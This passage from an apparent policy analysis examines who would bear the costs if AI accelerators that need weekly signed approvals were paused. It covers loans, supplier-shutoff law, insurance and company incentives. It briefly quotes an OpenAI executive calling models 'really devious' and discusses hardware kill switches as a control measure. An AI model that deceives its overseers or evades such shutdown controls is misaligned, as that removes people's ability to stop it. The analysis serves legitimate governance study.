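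If the chips stopped, the May agreement would still require the borrower, a CoreWeave subsidiary, to make its payments without deducting anything for claims of its own. The borrower must also keep a reserve equal to the next three months' interest and one month's repayment of principal.

Suppose the subsidiary has borrowed the full $3.1 billion and must repay the principal in equal monthly amounts over five years. Suppose also that SOFR is 3.65%, the level at which the fixed and floating parts of the March loan would cost the same. The May loan would then cost 8.15% a year, and the first month's payment would be about $73 million, including $21 million of interest. The reserve would hold about $114 million, so without revenue it would run out in the second month. Over a year without revenue, the subsidiary would owe about $850 million and would have to find $735 million of it elsewhere. If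 the lenders postponed all repayments of principal, a year's interest would still be $253 million, and the reserve would cover just over five months of it.

The subsidiary could default before it ran out of money. If anything suspends one of its customer contracts, it has 90 days to replace that contract with a similar one, and nobody would sign a new contract for chips that can't run. If the customer cancels the contract, the 90 days don't apply, so a customer with the same right as OpenAI to leave after 30 days could put the loan into default in the second month.

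The borrower's one remaining argument would be that the key holder caused the stoppage. The agreement lets lenders demand early repayment after a default "caused by any Credit Party", which means the borrower or its subsidiaries. That argument becomes much weaker once the borrower misses a payment, and if the borrower goes bankrupt, the whole loan falls due automatically. Early repayment within the first three years also triggers a penalty, which in the second year is 2% of the amount repaid, or up to $62 million.

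Lenders might still prefer to wait, because seizing the chips would gain them little during a pause. The May loan of $3.1 billion covers about 71% of the cost of the equipment, which implies that the equipment was worth roughly $4.3 billion when new. The agreement depreciates GPUs evenly over six years. If a pause began on the first day and the lenders let unpaid interest build up for 18 months, the debt would grow to about $3.5 billion while the equipment's depreciated value fell to $3.3 billion. Scarcity could make the chips worth more than that when they restarted. But before lending, a careful bank would want to know that approvals would continue for anyone it sold the chips to.

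Who bears the loss depends on whether anyone else guarantees the borrower's debt. In the May loan, CoreWeave's parent company guarantees the subsidiary's debt. Converge Digest describes the March loan as non-recourse, which normally means the lenders can claim only the chips and contracts pledged to them, so they could lose part of their money in a long pause. CoreWeave borrows unusually heavily against its chips. A hyperscaler with large profits from other businesses could keep paying through a pause, though it would lose the same income from each idle chip as CoreWeave would.

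### When a supplier switches off a customer

US lawyers call it electronic self-help when a supplier disables a customer's system instead of going to court. The best-known case involved the cosmetics company Revlon and Logisticon, a small firm that wrote software for Revlon's warehouses. The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990) reports that Revlon complained the software had never worked properly. On 9 October 1990, Revlon announced that it wanted to cancel the $1.2 million contract and would withhold further payments. A week later, Logisticon disabled the software remotely. Two distribution centres closed for three days, and Revlon sent hundreds of workers home.

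Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick* put the disputed bill at $180,000 and reported Revlon's claim that it had been unable to ship as much as $60 million of goods. By those figures, the supplier, Logisticon, could cause a loss over 300 times the debt. Revlon sued, but the companies settled, so no court ruled on whether Logisticon had acted lawfully.

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a 1999 model law for software and other digital information, required a supplier to give 15 days' notice before disabling software. If the supplier failed to do so, the customer could recover its wider business losses. The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents companies' in-house lawyers, objected that a customer might not be able to find a lawyer and get a court hearing within 15 days. A later revision of the model law banned such disabling. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted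 UCITA, so it has little direct force, but a chip buyer could reasonably ask for the same notice period. If approvals were weekly, a key holder would then have to announce a refusal at least two approvals in advance.

English law has also protected customers. In *Rubicon Computer Systems Limited v United Paints Limited (2000) 2 TCLR 453*, a supplier had put a time lock on a computer system it sold. The Court of Appeal applied the Sale of Goods Act 1979, under which a buyer can normally use its purchase without interference from the seller. The customer's loss was the price it had paid. The law firm Pinsent Masons, which summarises the case, notes that very few cases concern time locks.

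Buyers of chips that can be disabled remotely would be in a weaker position than Revlon, because they would have agreed to the lock in advance. UCITA was more lenient towards software that stopped automatically at the end of an agreed period, and a chip stopping when its weekly approval runs out is closer to that than to Logisticon's night-time intervention. Lenders have an even clearer right, because Section 9-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code allows them to make a borrower's equipment unusable after a default, provided they do so without a breach of the peace.

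### When a public body withholds approval

If a regulator refused an approval under a statute, the owner would have to challenge the decision, for example by arguing that the regulator had exceeded its powers or denied it a fair hearing. Paying a debt wouldn't restart the chips, and rules about suppliers and customers wouldn't normally apply. A court might order the regulator to decide again, but the chips could sit idle until the regulator did so.

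Compensation from the government would be harder to get. US law generally bars damages claims over officials' discretionary policy decisions. The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property, but a temporary restriction doesn't always count as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. Chips lose value much faster than land, which would help an owner's case, but having bought them knowing about the restriction would weaken it.

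An owner might have a better claim if the chips stopped because a regulator's staff carelessly let a signing system fail, since that would not be a policy decision. Even then, courts are often reluctant to award damages for lost income when nothing has been physically damaged. In Buterin's scheme, the key holders would be international bodies, which often have immunity from lawsuits in national courts. The owner might have nowhere to bring a claim unless the treaty behind the scheme created a tribunal or a compensation fund.

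## Could the risk be insured?

An owner that can't recover its losses from suppliers, customers or the key holder could try to insure against them. Insurance works well when only a few policyholders suffer a loss in any one year, but badly when a single cause hits many of them at once. A global pause would be an extreme example of such a correlated loss.

### Independent and correlated losses

Suppose 1,000 operators each face a 1% yearly chance of losing $100 million, roughly what an operator would lose at Nscale's average price if five megawatts of its chips were paused for 18 months. If the losses are independent, as fires in separate buildings usually are, about ten operators suffer one in a typical year. Yearly claims average $1 billion, with a standard deviation of about $315 million, and a $2 billion fund would cover them in about 998 years out of 1,000.

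Now suppose that a single cause produces all the losses, so that claims are zero in 99 years of 100 and $100 billion in the remaining year. The average is still $1 billion a year, but an insurer that charged each operator $1 million a year would need a century of premiums to pay for one pause, and the pause could come in the first year.

The general formula is:

variance of total claims = n × p × (1 − p) × L² × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

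Here n is the number of operators, p is each one's yearly chance of a loss, L is the size of the loss, and ρ is the correlation between any two operators' losses. The correlation is 0 if the losses are independent and 1 if they always happen together. Because the formula multiplies ρ by n − 1, even a weak correlation can greatly increase the variance in a large pool. With 1,000 operators, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) from $315 million to just over $1 billion, and a correlation of 1 raises it to almost $10 billion.

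Correlated losses also make cover more expensive, because the insurer needs a fund large enough to pay claims in the worst year. Suppose investors supply the part of the fund that premiums don't, and want a yearly return 5 percentage points above that on safe assets. With independent losses and a $2 billion fund, each operator would pay about $1.05 million a year. With fully correlated losses and a $100 billion fund, each would pay about $5.7 million for the same expected payout of $1 million. Most operators would probably decline cover at that price.

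Insurers cover some correlated losses, such as hurricane damage, by spreading their business across the world, because a hurricane in Florida doesn't make an earthquake in Japan more likely. But a worldwide pause would leave no unaffected region to balance the claims. It would probably also lower AI companies' share prices, and so the value of insurers' investments, just as the claims arrived.

The COVID-19 lockdowns are the nearest precedent for governments stopping businesses in many countries at once. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, found that insurers would need 150 years of business interruption premiums to make up for the output lost in 2020, according to its *In the pandemic, insurers can absorb customer health and life claims* (2020). That estimate compares a loss of $4.5 trillion with premiums of $30 billion a year, according to Insurance Journal's *It Would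 Take P/C Insurers 150 Years to Pay COVID-19 Business Interruption* (2020). The trade publication Intelligent Insurer reported that Kai-Uwe Schanz, the association's deputy managing director, told a conference that coordinated government action had removed the element of randomness, and that correlation makes capital requirements "go through the roof".

A pause in AI computing would cost far less than the lockdowns did, because it would directly stop only one kind of equipment. The loss would still be large by insurers' standards. At Nscale's price, it would be about $19 billion per gigawatt of chips over 18 months, so $30 billion would cover only about 1.6 gigawatts.

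### Fair signatures make losses correlated

With Buterin's common signature, a missed approval causes losses for every operator at the same moment. The signature protects buyers from unfair treatment, but it also removes the independence between losses that an insurer would need.

Petrie's designs, in which a key holder can refuse a single owner, would produce some independent losses. An insurer could pool losses from mistakes such as a clerk entering the wrong serial numbers for one data centre, but would probably exclude refusals caused by owners breaking the rules. Individual approvals would still leave a large correlated risk, because one crash of the key holder's system could stop everybody's chips.

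### What existing policies would pay for

Nobody has sold a policy written for chips that can be disabled remotely. The wording of existing policies gives an idea of what insurers would pay if an owner bought these chips and kept its current insurance.

| Type of cover | A lapse | A pause |
|---|---|---|
| Property and business interruption | No, because nothing is damaged | No |
| Cyber | Perhaps, if the operator's own mistake or an attack on its systems caused it | Very unlikely |
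| Dependence on a supplier | Perhaps, if the key holder counts as a contracted supplier | Very unlikely |
| Political risk | Unlikely | Unlikely if it applies to everyone |
| Payout for measured downtime | Yes, if the policy doesn't exclude it | At most, the first days or weeks |

**Property and business interruption.** Many US insurers use standard forms drafted by the Insurance Services Office. Its *Business Income (and Extra Expense) Coverage Form* (2011) covers lost income only if "direct physical loss of or damage to property" caused the interruption. A chip that stops while waiting for approval is undamaged, so its stoppage would not meet this condition. The form also covers closures where the authorities prohibit access to the site because of damage to someone else's property within a mile. That cover starts after 72 hours and lasts for up to four weeks. For interruptions caused by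 corrupted data, the default limit is $2,500 a year.

The companion form, Insurance Services Office's *Causes of Loss* (2011), excludes losses from the enforcement of any law that regulates the use of property. It also excludes losses caused by acts or decisions of any organisation or government body, including "the failure to act or decide". A key holder's failure to sign, whether deliberate or accidental, would closely fit that wording. Even after a fire, the insurer wouldn't pay for any extra loss caused by the "suspension, lapse or cancellation of any license", unless the interruption directly caused the licence to lapse. The drafters presumably had business permits in mind, but an insurer could apply the same words to a chip's approval.

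Large operators negotiate their own policies and can buy cover for interruptions without physical damage, but most seem to be exposed even to ordinary outages. Wood (2026), in *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy*, reports that three financial regulators have each answered the problem differently, and that none of their answers settles who pays when a facility stops operating.

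Cyber insurance looks more promising because it doesn't require physical damage. Chubb's *Cyber Enterprise Risk Management Version 2.2* (2022), a policy wording for customers outside the United States, covers lost profit when a computer system stops working, but only if the sole and direct cause is on a short list that includes hacking, human error and programming error. The policyholder, or a company that runs its systems under a written contract, must have made the error, and the hacker must have attacked one of those systems. A crash or a hack at the key holder would therefore fall outside the list.

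Insurance might cover an operator's own mistake. Human error counts only if it leads to a loss of data, but Chubb defines data to include a system's capacity to process information. If an employee forgot to pass on an approval and the chips stopped, the operator could argue that it had lost that capacity.

Two exclusions would make other claims harder. The first covers any failure of outside infrastructure, and its examples include a "Certificate Authority", a body that signs digital certificates so that computers can tell whether a website is genuine. An insurer could argue that the exclusion also applies to a key holder, because a key holder too signs messages that other people's machines rely on.

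The other exclusion applies to losses that arise when a public authority orders the "restriction of operations, closure, or shutdown" of any computer system, which describes a pause well. It makes an exception for official action aimed only at the policyholder's own system, in response to an attack aimed only at that system. An operator might therefore still be able to claim if a regulator stopped only its chips because hackers had seized them. Buterin's common signature would not let any key holder stop just one operator's chips.

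Lloyd's of London is a marketplace where groups of investors share large or unusual risks. It requires its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's security or ability to function (Latham & Watkins, *War Exclusion Developments in Cyber Insurance Policies*, 2023). One model clause that meets this requirement is the Lloyd's Market Association's *War Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2* (2025). Its definition of a cyber operation includes a state's use of a computer system to "disrupt, deny access to or, degrade functionality of" another.

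A national regulator that set its signing server to refuse approvals would arguably be carrying out a cyber operation under that definition. If it unplugged the server instead, an insurer would find it harder to argue that the regulator had used a computer to stop the chips. An accidental lapse wouldn't qualify, because the definition requires a state to act for a purpose. The clause defines a state as a sovereign state, so an international key holder wouldn't count unless a government directed or controlled it.

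If a pause did count as a cyber operation, the clause would remove all cover where the pause caused major harm to a country's defence or to essential services such as banks and hospitals. If the harm was less severe, the insurer would pay up to a limit written into the policy, or nothing if the limit was left blank.

Insurers can choose from dozens of other wordings. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) lists the approved ones, several of which combine a war exclusion with an infrastructure exclusion. One clause, drafted by the broker Marsh, kept cover for losses outside the countries at war. Lloyd's does not allow syndicates to use it in policies that start in January 2025 or later.

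**Dependence on a supplier.** Some policies cover income lost when a supplier's systems fail. Chubb offers this cover for systems that another company runs for the policyholder under a written contract, such as a cloud service. A business that rents GPUs could therefore have a claim if its cloud operator made a mistake and lost an approval. The operator could not make that claim on its own policy if the key holder failed, because it has no contract with the key holder. A written service agreement between them might solve that problem, but the infrastructure exclusion could still apply.

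**Political risk.** Companies that invest abroad can insure against a government seizing their property or cancelling their permits. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, the World Bank's political risk insurer, mainly covers investments in developing countries. Its founding convention excludes non-discriminatory measures that governments normally take to regulate economic activity, which would probably include a pause that stopped everyone. It also excludes government actions to which the investor has agreed, so a buyer that had accepted the lock in its purchase contract might have trouble claiming. Political risk cover is best suited to cases where a government singles out one foreign owner.

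**Payouts for measured downtime.** Under parametric insurance, the insurer pays an agreed sum when a measurement passes a threshold. A policy might pay $100,000 for each hour of downtime after the first eight. The policyholder doesn't need to prove physical damage or the exact size of its loss. The measurement would have to test the accelerator itself, not just the server's connection. Buterin's optional public blockchain could provide another trigger, since anyone could see whether the week's signatures had appeared.

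This type of cover would suit short lapses best. At Nscale's price, a gigawatt earns about $258 million a week. If a lapse stopped 20 gigawatts for a week and every owner had full cover, insurers would owe about $5.2 billion, a large loss but one the market could bear. An 18-month pause over the same 20 gigawatts would cost $383 billion. An insurer could therefore cover only the first week or two.

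### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty software update that crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide. It was an accident with a single technical cause, so it resembles a lapse more than a pause. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. The average loss per company ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* breaks the losses down by sector, and health care lost the most, $1.94 billion.

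Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud outages, expected cyber insurers to pay no more than 10–20% of the total, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. Many companies had policies with large deductibles and limits that were low compared with what an outage could cost. Gorelick (2024) reported for Bloomberg that estimates by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and the risk modeller CyberCube also implied that the vast majority of the damage was uninsured.

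Afterwards, insurers paid more attention to how many of their customers depended on the same technology supplier, but they stayed in the market, and cyber insurance prices kept falling. They already had ways to limit such losses. Chubb's January 2022 wording, for example, has separate limits for "widespread events", including faults that spread through the software supply chain. The insured loss was also small enough for the industry to absorb.

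Owners of remotely disableable chips would probably recover a smaller share of their losses from insurers than CrowdStrike's customers did. Those customers had a contract with the company that caused the failure, which helped them qualify for cover for supplier failures. Their technicians could also repair machines one at a time, and many businesses were running again within days. A chip operator's technicians could not restart a locked chip until the key holder signed an approval.

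### How much data-centre cover is for sale

Insurers have expanded their data-centre business quickly. S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* estimates that data centres could generate $10 billion of new premiums in 2026, twice what the whole aviation insurance market collects in a year. Brokers have assembled groups of insurers to cover the largest projects jointly. Marsh launched one such group, Nimbus, in June 2025. Nimbus now offers up to $2.7 billion of cover for a construction project, including delays and business interruption, according to Insurance Journal's *Marsh Risk Expands Nimbus Facility for Major Data Center Projects* (2026). Aon expanded a similar programme to $5 billion in July 2026, according to the data-centre site Baxtel. The trade site Artemis reports that Aon has also arranged the first reinsurance contract specifically for data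 centres, which puts up to $5 billion of capital behind one insurer.

Data center values have grown faster than the insurance available for them. S&P Global Ratings puts the insurable value of a single large campus at $20–30 billion, while some large insurers will each risk no more than a few billion dollars on one. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* that up to half the value of such a campus may be uninsured. These limits apply to risks that insurers understand fairly well, such as fire and storm damage. If Aon's entire $5 billion were available for a pause, it would cover about a quarter of the loss for one gigawatt of capacity.

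Lost income is harder to insure than buildings. S&P Global Ratings expects hyperscalers to keep covering much of this risk through captive insurers, which are insurance companies that they own. A captive lets a hyperscaler set money aside and gives it access to reinsurance, but the group still bears any loss that the captive does not pass on to reinsurers. Amazon or Microsoft could perhaps survive a pause under this arrangement, but a specialist cloud with heavy debts could not, and its lenders often require insurance as a condition of the loan. Delpuech (2026), in *Boom in Hyperscale Data Centers Puts Re/Insurers to the Test*, warns that gaps in cover could limit how lenders finance data centres, even without the added risk of a lock.

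Another problem is that most commercial policies last a year, while an owner expects to use its chips for about five. As a pause became more likely, insurers would raise prices or refuse to renew. Many insurers similarly began to exclude terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and infectious disease in 2020. An owner could therefore lose its cover just before a pause began.

### Could governments stand behind the insurers?

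When private insurers withdraw from a risk, governments sometimes take on the largest losses. The Geneva Association (2021) concluded that insurers alone couldn't cover business interruption in a pandemic and set out four ways for governments to help: insuring businesses directly, reinsuring their insurers, running a form of social insurance, or paying for losses afterward. The terrorism insurance schemes in the United States and Britain take the second approach.

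The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses. The government shares the cost if the Treasury certifies an attack and the industry's losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $5 billion of claims would pay $1.16 billion, and the government would pay $3.84 billion. The scheme covers up to $100 billion of industry losses a year. The government charges nothing in advance but can recover some of its costs later through a surcharge on policyholders.

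In Britain, insurers pay premiums into Pool Re, a fund they set up with the government in 1993 after IRA bombings in the City of London. If the fund runs out, the Treasury lends it whatever it needs to pay claims, and Pool Re pays the Treasury for this guarantee. At first the scheme covered only losses that followed physical damage. After the London Bridge attack in 2017, a police cordon closed undamaged businesses around Borough Market for days, and in 2019 Parliament allowed Pool Re to cover such losses. An owner of locked chips would also need cover for losses without physical damage.

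A government backstop could make cover much cheaper. In the example with 1,000 operators and fully correlated losses, suppose private insurers paid the first $5 billion of losses from a pause and the government paid the other $95 billion. The government's average cost would be $950 million a year, or $950,000 per operator. It could charge that amount without keeping $95 billion in reserve, because it can borrow after the event and repay over decades. Operators would pay perhaps a fifth of what private investors would charge to cover the whole risk.

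Unlike a terrorist attack, a pause is a loss that the government may cause itself. Governments try to prevent terrorist attacks, and insuring against them gives officials one more reason to do so. If a government had promised to cover a pause, officials would know that withholding a signature would cost the Treasury $95 billion. That might stop them from using the power carelessly, but it might also make them hesitate in the emergency for which the chips were built. Under Buterin's scheme, any one of three bodies can cause a pause by withholding its signature, so a finance ministry's objections wouldn't necessarily prevent one. The ministry could still influence any key holder that relied on its government for money.

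The government would also have an interest in deciding that a stoppage didn't qualify. Under the US terrorism scheme, the Treasury decides which attacks count, and it did not certify the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. An owner would want an independent body to decide, or a trigger that leaves no room for judgement, such as 14 days without a valid signature.

If the key holders are international, the government that pays for a pause may not be the one that caused it. If a body based in Europe refused to sign, a US backstop would leave American taxpayers paying for a decision their government might have opposed. A treaty could split the cost among countries, for instance in proportion to each country's computing power. A country with many data centres would then pay a large share, which would give it a strong reason to demand control of a key.

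If rents had fallen since the policy began, generous cover could also pay an owner more during a pause than it would earn by running its chips, and the owner might even lobby for a pause. Insurers usually address this problem by making the policyholder bear part of the loss. For example, a scheme that paid 70% of current earnings would still leave an owner renting out one megawatt of chips at Nscale's price almost $6 million short after an 18-month pause.

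## Would cloud operators, AI developers and other companies accept the chips?

Insurance, contracts and loans would leave most of the cost of a long pause with the companies that own accelerators or depend on them, so those companies would need a reason to buy chips that can be disabled remotely. The largest already monitor their hardware closely, and OpenAI's head of hardware has called for kill switches. But in each case, the owner either runs the control itself or has to agree to it.

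### Controls that owners already accept

Google tracks the location of the AI chips in its data centres for security purposes, according to two unnamed sources in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Google did not comment. If the sources are right, location verification works at the scale of a very large cloud operator. But Google is tracking its own chips, and it decides for itself what to do if one turns up in the wrong place.

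Nvidia offers something closer to outside monitoring. Customers who choose to use its fleet software, now called Fleet Intelligence, install a small program that sends power, temperature and fault readings to an Nvidia cloud service. The service can also show where the GPUs are. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, it estimates a chip's position from signal delays, about as accurately as a guess based on an internet address. Nvidia doesn't charge for the service and developed it with feedback from the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

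On Nvidia's newer chips, the service also checks every day that nobody has tampered with the GPU. The GPU signs a description of its configuration, and an Nvidia server compares this with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Operators that sign up have therefore accepted a regular exchange of signed messages between their chips and somebody else's server, which is much of what an approval would involve. But a fail only produces a warning on the customer's dashboard. Nvidia says the software can't change how a GPU operates. Wccftech, citing Reuters, quotes the company as saying its GPUs contain no feature that would let it or a "remote actor" disable them. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) wants US law to make location checks compulsory, which would take away the operators' choice but leave the chips running.

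Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, asked for much stronger controls at a conference in September 2025. According to The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*, he wanted safety built into the hardware because "the models are really devious" and he wanted to be certain that people could still shut them down. He proposed real-time kill switches in the orchestration layer, the part of a computing cluster that assigns work to its chips. He also wanted chips to detect unusual patterns of computation and enforce safety rules in protected areas of their circuitry. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reported the same remarks.

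Ho described a switch inside the cluster that would protect a company from its own models. The company running the cluster would presumably decide when to use it, and the chips would keep working until then. Buterin's chips would stop unless three outside bodies acted every week, so Ho's remarks are weak evidence that OpenAI would accept Buterin's scheme. But a company that wants kill switches in its own clusters can't easily argue that nobody should build them into hardware.

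### Would it help if every rival stopped too?

AI companies are reluctant to slow down alone, so a scheme that stopped all of them at once might appeal to them. In September 2026 the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The industry's proposals depended on companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). As of December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). The wider industry, however, is split over a coordinated slowdown, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026).

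Buterin's common signature seems to offer what these executives want. Withholding it would stop every covered machine at the same time, so no company would have to trust a rival's promise to stop. Companies that would obey a legal pause anyway have the most to gain. They would lose no extra computing time during the pause, and the chips would prevent a less scrupulous rival from continuing in secret.

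However, an executive can support slower development without agreeing to let the chips stand idle. A lab that stops building more powerful models can keep selling the ones it has. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a voluntary pause in which a lab moves staff from frontier research to safety and product work. Buterin's pause would also stop the chips that serve customers, so the lab would lose most of its income along with its research.

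An example shows how a company's choice depends on its rival's. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year from AI services, and each must choose between remotely disableable chips and ordinary ones. The chance of an 18-month pause is 22%, the five-year figure for h = 5%. During a pause, a company with disableable chips loses 95% of its earnings, or $14.25 billion. If only one company's chips stop, that company also loses customers worth $15 billion to the other. Let V be the value each company puts on a working pause button, and suppose the button works only if both companies buy disableable chips. The table gives the first company's expected gain or loss.

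| | Rival buys disableable chips | Rival buys ordinary chips |
|---|---|---|
| Company buys disableable chips | V − $3.1 billion | −$6.4 billion |
| Company buys ordinary chips | +$3.3 billion | 0 |

If V is less than $3.1 billion, both companies are better off with ordinary chips. If V is between $3.1 billion and $6.4 billion, both would gain if both bought disableable chips, but each would gain more by buying ordinary ones while its rival bought disableable ones, so only a binding rule would get both to buy them. If V is above $6.4 billion, each company would buy disableable chips if it were sure that the other would, but neither would want to be the only one. The dollar amounts are invented, but the same three cases arise whenever a company that stops alone loses customers to one that keeps going.

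Companies may not reason this way. Irving argues that they seldom act on ambiguous evidence about how rivals will respond, so a conditional promise to pause is not always easier to get than a pause itself. Once installed, the chips would remove the need to judge how rivals will respond, but companies would still have to make that judgement when deciding what to buy.

### Why rivals might not stop equally

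The argument for stopping together assumes that a pause leaves every company in the same relative position, which is true only if the scheme covers the same share of each company's computing power. Suppose two developers have equal computing power, and the scheme covers 99% of one's chips and 95% of the other's. During a pause, the first would keep 1% of its computing power and the second 5%, five times as much. If the scheme covered 60% and 56% instead, the same four-point gap would leave them with 40% and 44%, which is nearly equal. Small exemptions therefore matter most when a scheme is almost complete, as Buterin's would have to be to cut computing power by 90–99%.

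Companies would also join at different speeds. Suppose two rivals each replace a fifth of their chips every year, but only one buys replacements that need approvals. After two years, a pause would shut off 40% of that company's chips and none of its rival's. Each company therefore has a reason to wait, and perhaps to stock up on ordinary chips before the scheme begins.

Some of the largest buyers also design their own chips, such as Google's TPUs. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would design 10 gigawatts of accelerators and deploy them with the chip company Broadcom by the end of 2029. At Nscale's average price, that capacity would rent for about $135 billion a year. OpenAI has since presented one such chip, Jalapeño, which runs finished models, and says that designing more of its own equipment makes its services more efficient. If a scheme covered only Nvidia's products, these companies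 could keep running much of their business while developers that rent Nvidia GPUs had to stop. A rule that applied at the factories could also cover custom chips, since very few companies can manufacture them. Rivals would still want an inspector to confirm that a company designing its own chips had not left itself a way to bypass the approval requirement.

Even if every accelerator in the world stopped at the same moment, some companies would be hurt more than others. Amazon would still earn money from its shops and Microsoft from its office software. A developer that sells only AI would lose nearly all its sales while still paying its staff, and a specialist cloud company with loans like CoreWeave's could default within months. Richer competitors could then buy the failed company's chips cheaply and have a larger share of the market when approvals resumed.

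A company that expects to pull further ahead has another reason to refuse the chips. Suppose the leader has twice as much computing power as its nearest rival and expects to triple it every year, while the rival doubles its own. After 18 months without a pause, the leader would have about 3.7 times as much as the rival. A pause would prevent that growth, but the rival could still read published research, hire the leader's staff and try out ideas on small machines, so it might even catch up. However, a leader that feared being overtaken might welcome a pause, and its rivals would dislike one, because it would preserve the leader's advantage in computing power.

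The developer most likely to buy the chips willingly is one that already wants a pause and has enough cash to survive it. Even that company would want proof that its rivals couldn't avoid the pause. The hyperscalers have the cash, but they also have the best alternatives to buying these chips because they can design their own.

### Companies that use only a few chips

Most other companies rent accelerators, so they would not have to agree to the chip's terms themselves. They would see only the cloud operator's price and uptime promise, which probably wouldn't cover outages caused by missed approvals. A hospital or factory that owns a few servers might fall outside Buterin's scheme, which covers only industrial-scale hardware. Petrie's designs put the stopping mechanism in each accelerator, so they could affect even the owner of a single machine.

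For an owner like that, a stoppage can matter far more than the price of the chips. Suppose a factory uses four accelerators, which cost $120,000, to inspect products on a line that makes $400,000 worth of goods a day. If the line can't run without the inspections, a missed week holds up $2.8 million of output, about 23 times what the chips cost. One missed week every ten years would hold up $280,000 of output a year on average, while a 5% discount on the chips would save the factory $6,000 once. No realistic discount would make up for that, but if human inspectors or a slower model on ordinary processors could take over well enough, the factory might hardly care about the lock.

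A hospital that uses AI to help read scans has a fallback, because radiologists can read scans unaided, though more slowly. It would lose that fallback if it had cut its staff because the AI worked well. Nvidia states in its standard notices that its products are not designed or warranted for medical or life-support equipment, or for other uses where a failure could injure someone. A company that builds Nvidia chips into a medical device therefore already bears the risk that they fail, and it would probably have to convince health regulators that patients stay safe when an approval doesn't arrive.

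### What EU rules require of banks

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the European Union have less freedom to accept this kind of dependence. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires them to keep important services running when computer systems fail, including their suppliers' systems. A firm remains fully responsible for a service even if a supplier runs the computers.

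Before a firm signs a technology contract that supports a critical or important function, DORA requires it to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. The contract must set service levels, allow the firm and its supervisors to inspect the supplier, and let the firm end the contract in certain circumstances. The firm also needs a tested plan for moving the work elsewhere without disrupting its customers.

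A bank would struggle to meet these requirements for a key holder. If AWS fails, a bank with a good exit plan can move to Google Cloud. But if both clouds use covered chips, moving won't help when a key holder stops signing approvals. The bank would also have no contract with the key holder, so it would have no right to inspect the key holder's systems or demand a level of service.

DORA might not treat the key holder as a supplier. Its definition of technology services includes ongoing digital services, which could cover weekly signatures, but the law's preamble excludes public authorities that provide such services while carrying out state functions. That exclusion would reduce a bank's paperwork, but the bank would still have to keep its services running. EU rules give clearing houses, which guarantee trades between buyers and sellers in financial markets, no more than two hours to restore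 their critical functions. If any of those functions depended on the chips, a clearing house would miss that limit when a signature came a day late.

DORA lets a bank use chips that can be disabled remotely, but gives it strong reasons to keep critical functions off them or to have a backup on hardware that needs no approval. Work that can wait, such as testing investment models, could still run on them. Cloud operators would face this pressure too. In November 2025, EU supervisors put AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft on a list of critical suppliers that they oversee directly, and they would want to know why all three depended on the same approval signatures.

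### Intel's paid unlocking

Intel appears to have ended Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues named as a similar commercial product. Intel shipped some Xeon server processors with certain functions switched off, including circuits that speed up encryption and the movement of data. Customers could pay once to unlock a function permanently or pay according to use. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. The newer Xeon 6 processors don't offer the scheme, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*.

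Intel made no formal announcement, so the reasons are partly guesswork. Tom's Hardware points to complaints that Intel wanted customers to pay again for circuits they had already bought. TechRadar's *'Widely panned' is an understatement! Intel kills pay-as-you-go hardware upgrades* adds that large cloud operators showed little interest in the extra fees, and that an earlier Intel scheme, which sold upgrade codes for a cheap Pentium processor, had met the same hostility. Cost-cutting could also explain why Intel archived the software. Tom's Hardware's *Intel shutters open source evangelism program and archives key community projects* reports that Intel closed many similar projects during a restructuring. Cost-cutting alone seems less likely to explain why Intel left the feature out of new processors.

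Intel's experience suggests that charging buyers to open a lock is risky, but it is less useful for predicting how they would react to a lock that costs nothing to open. Intel's customers could ignore the offer and still have a working processor, and they seem to have objected mainly to the price. A buyer of remotely disableable chips might pay nothing for the key holder's approval, but couldn't run the chips at all without it.

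### Nvidia's leased licences

Nvidia's virtual GPU software has lasted much longer, through at least 19 main releases, although it can slow a customer's chips almost to a halt. The software lets several virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on one server, share a physical GPU. Each virtual machine borrows a licence from a licence server when it starts and must keep renewing it.

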